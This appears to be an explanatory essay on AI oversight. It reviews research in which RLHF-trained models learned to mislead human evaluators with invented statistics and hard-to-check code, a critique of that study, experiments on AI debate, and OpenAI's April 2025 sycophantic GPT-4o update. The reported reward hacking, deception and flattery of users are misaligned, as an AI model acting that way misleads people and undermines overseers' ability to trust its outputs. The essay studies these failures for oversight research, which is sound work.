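Developers use AI judges mainly because human judgment is slow and expensive. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model trains on those predictions without further human involvement. A language model that has learned to score well with the reward model might also fool people, or it might write answers that people immediately reject.

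### Training a model on approval

The best-known test of this comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards:

- The *true reward* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The *training reward* is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, and the only one of the three that the model trains on.

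One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model, Llama-2-7B, chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

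The other task was to write programs for problems from APPS, the collection that Hammond and Adam-Day also used. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest of its problem's tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

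Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had the full passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people accepted |
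|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column compares results on the same questions, those that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance.

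Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from after training. Most of the evaluators, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors than before (between 71% and 90% in each setup).

Training had made errors in the arguments and programs harder to see. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

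The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on running tests. In one example, the programs from before and after training were both wrong. People could easily find the error in the earlier program because it was in a short, separate function. The later program passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

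As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards used in the main runs. On the reading questions, the true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward better arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The persuasiveness in the main runs therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

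### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much of this applies to ordinary RLHF. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the training reward rose and accuracy slipped, matching Wen and colleagues' automatic results. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

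They then read the code and found that the reading task lacked most of the reading:

- Neither reward model saw the passage during reinforcement learning. Each saw only the question, the two options and the model's response, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific reward model had also learned to score arguments without the passage.
- The language model saw only the start of the passage, because the code cut its prompt to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that the shortened version was not enough to settle the answer in 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

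The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find harder to check. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect on programs.

Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of a prover-verifier game requires a prover that could solve the task and a verifier that could solve it with the prover's help. On most of the reading questions, neither condition held. The language model could only guess, and its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after. The reward model could not check the guess, so training could improve only how the argument sounded.

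Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations really came from the passage. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased.

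In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed most of the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they report that the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although they say in their summary that it does. The new language model or the new prompts must also have made a difference.

Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the training reward rises while accuracy falls. In the run without the text, the reward rose and accuracy hardly moved, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported for human approval and correctness. The reruns had no human judges, so we don't know whether that model's arguments would have fooled people. The reruns also left out the programming task and the task-specific setup, where acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Each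 run with full passages took about three days on eight powerful graphics processors.

They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how large the effect is and whether it appears in standard training on ratings from paid annotators.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the longer version of the post. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since a person with little time can't check a long article either. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem. They did not instruct the model to deceive anyone or explicitly reward deception. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention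 is a matter of degree.

The reply is right that a flawed reward is different from an instruction to deceive. It is less convincing about realism, because the human evaluators in the study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model had no access to it. The reply also cites earlier debate experiments in which the judges could not read the text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater and a tool for verifying quotations.

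The two sides also disagree about disclosure. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper never mentions the missing information. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it. A reader therefore could not have learned about the problem from the table.

The re-examination doesn't undermine the human judgments. People who had the full passage accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training than before. So a model that learns to persuade a judge who can't check the facts can also become better at persuading people who can, at least when they have only three minutes. This is a serious result for any developer whose reward model lacks information it needs, but it doesn't establish how often standard RLHF has the same effect.

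The programming result has held up best, because its training reward measured something real and the faults affected a minority of the problems. But it rests on ten evaluators and a reward that used only two tests. The control run slightly weakens the criticism of the reading task, because accuracy rose in that run when the reward was correct. If the run used the same shortened passages, the model must have found useful clues in the remaining text or in the wording of the options.

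### Early debates in front of people

The evaluators in these experiments heard from one adviser. Debate adds a second adviser who gains by exposing the first, but the earliest tests with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, showed people one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by other people. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate.

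Parrish and colleagues then added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side, and a larger bonus if that side was wrong. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the passage. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% of the time with both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments again had no clear effect.

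A plausible reason is that the judges already had the evidence, so the debaters had little to add. In both conditions, the judges saw short excerpts that the writers had selected, and the earlier study had found that such excerpts improved accuracy. The judges could also search the passage themselves. Poor writing was probably not the reason. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments, the average was above 7 out of 10, and those for correct answers scored higher.

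Michael and colleagues (2023) later found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the passage but the judge could not, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In these experiments, a consultant is a lone adviser who defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same arrangement with AI debaters. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about science-fiction stories in front of judges without access to the stories. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and judges were to trust only verified quotations. The debaters' combined word limit was the same as a consultant's.

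| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89% on a slightly harder selection of questions. Human judges of a debate came close to that score without the text, although readers should score above 89% on the slightly easier questions that Khan and colleagues kept.

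They also varied how persuasive the debaters were. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the one it rated most convincing. This selection method rewards persuasion without using the true label, much like the training rewards in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones.

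### Why persuasion can help when there are two sides

A simple model explains how the same pressure can have opposite effects. Suppose that an argument's force is the sum of its style, s, and its evidence, which is e₁ for the correct answer and e₀ for the wrong one. Style includes anything that works equally well for either answer, such as a confident tone. A judge who hears one adviser accepts the argument with probability σ(s + e), where σ, the function in the verifier's loss that Kirchner and colleagues used, turns any number into a probability. A judge who hears both sides chooses the correct answer with probability:

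σ((s + e₁) − (s + e₀)) = σ(e₁ − e₀)

The two sides' styles cancel out in a debate, but a lone adviser's style makes the judge more likely to believe the adviser, whether the adviser is right or wrong. The table uses hypothetical figures in which training mostly improves style and slightly improves the evidence for correct answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Style, s | 0 | 3 |
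| Evidence for the correct answer, e₁ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Evidence for the wrong answer, e₀ | −1 | −1 |
| Lone adviser: correct answers accepted | 73% | 99% |
| Lone adviser: wrong answers accepted | 27% | 88% |
| Judge's accuracy with a lone adviser | 73% | 55% |
| Judge's accuracy with a debate | 88% | 92% |

If a lone adviser always convinces the judge, the judge is right only 50% of the time, because half of the assigned answers are wrong. Optimization also helps an adviser more when its answer is wrong, since an adviser with a correct answer was already convincing the judge most of the time. Khan and colleagues saw this pattern in their consultants.

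Khan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their debaters. They rated each debater separately for arguing correct and incorrect answers, using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64% of the time and one rated 200 points above wins about 76%. Debaters generally had higher ratings for correct answers, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

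The advantage may not grow with more training. In the model above, a debate gets worse if training raises e₀ faster than e₁, which can happen when debaters can invent evidence and the judge can't check it. The quotation tool blocked the easiest way to invent evidence, although a debater could still quote a real sentence out of context. The effects of style also cancel only if both sides have equal skill and equal opportunity to use it. In debate training with AI judges, for example, a critic with no word limit won almost every time. Choosing among 16 drafts also applies much weaker optimization pressure than a long training run.

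### Newer studies with human judges

Two later studies tested debates on real-world questions about which judges already had beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on judges with either mainstream or skeptical views of the disease. Across 448 sessions of each format, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultants also tended to make judges more confident whether or not the judges were right, while judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate.

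Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar technologies, such as "mirror life", and chose the groups so that about half of each started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, with no hidden text to quote from. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

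The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is much weaker. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions would also be a poor source of training labels.

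Combining several people's judgments improved accuracy, perhaps more than better arguments would have. Carro and colleagues found that the majority vote of several people who had seen a debate was correct 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. The 28% of judgments in which people were most confident were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments.

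AI judges gained less from the same debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, several other models hardly changed, and one small open model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges started far above the human ones, so they had less room to improve. Still, a debate format that helps people may not help the AI judge that replaces them in training.

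Both studies support debate as a way to inform people. But neither trained its debaters to win, so they don't show whether debaters whose rewards depended on the verdict would mislead human judges.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users usually get advice from one model, which companies may train on the users' approval. This training could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in the preference data companies collect, people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their own views. Both people and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

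On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

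The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback, and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

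The tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

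This incident shows that a sycophantic model can pass a major developer's checks and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. Isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward would require comparing two versions of the update that differed only in that reward. One incident also doesn't show how often such updates go wrong.

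Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance, but no one did so here, because most of these conversations had no true label to compare with. The users were also judging answers about their own lives and opinions, so flattery could sway them in ways it could not sway a paid annotator checking a program. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting that training on user feedback has misled people but doubting the evidence about annotators.

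OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good. These changes give more influence to testers whose approval is not part of the model's reward.
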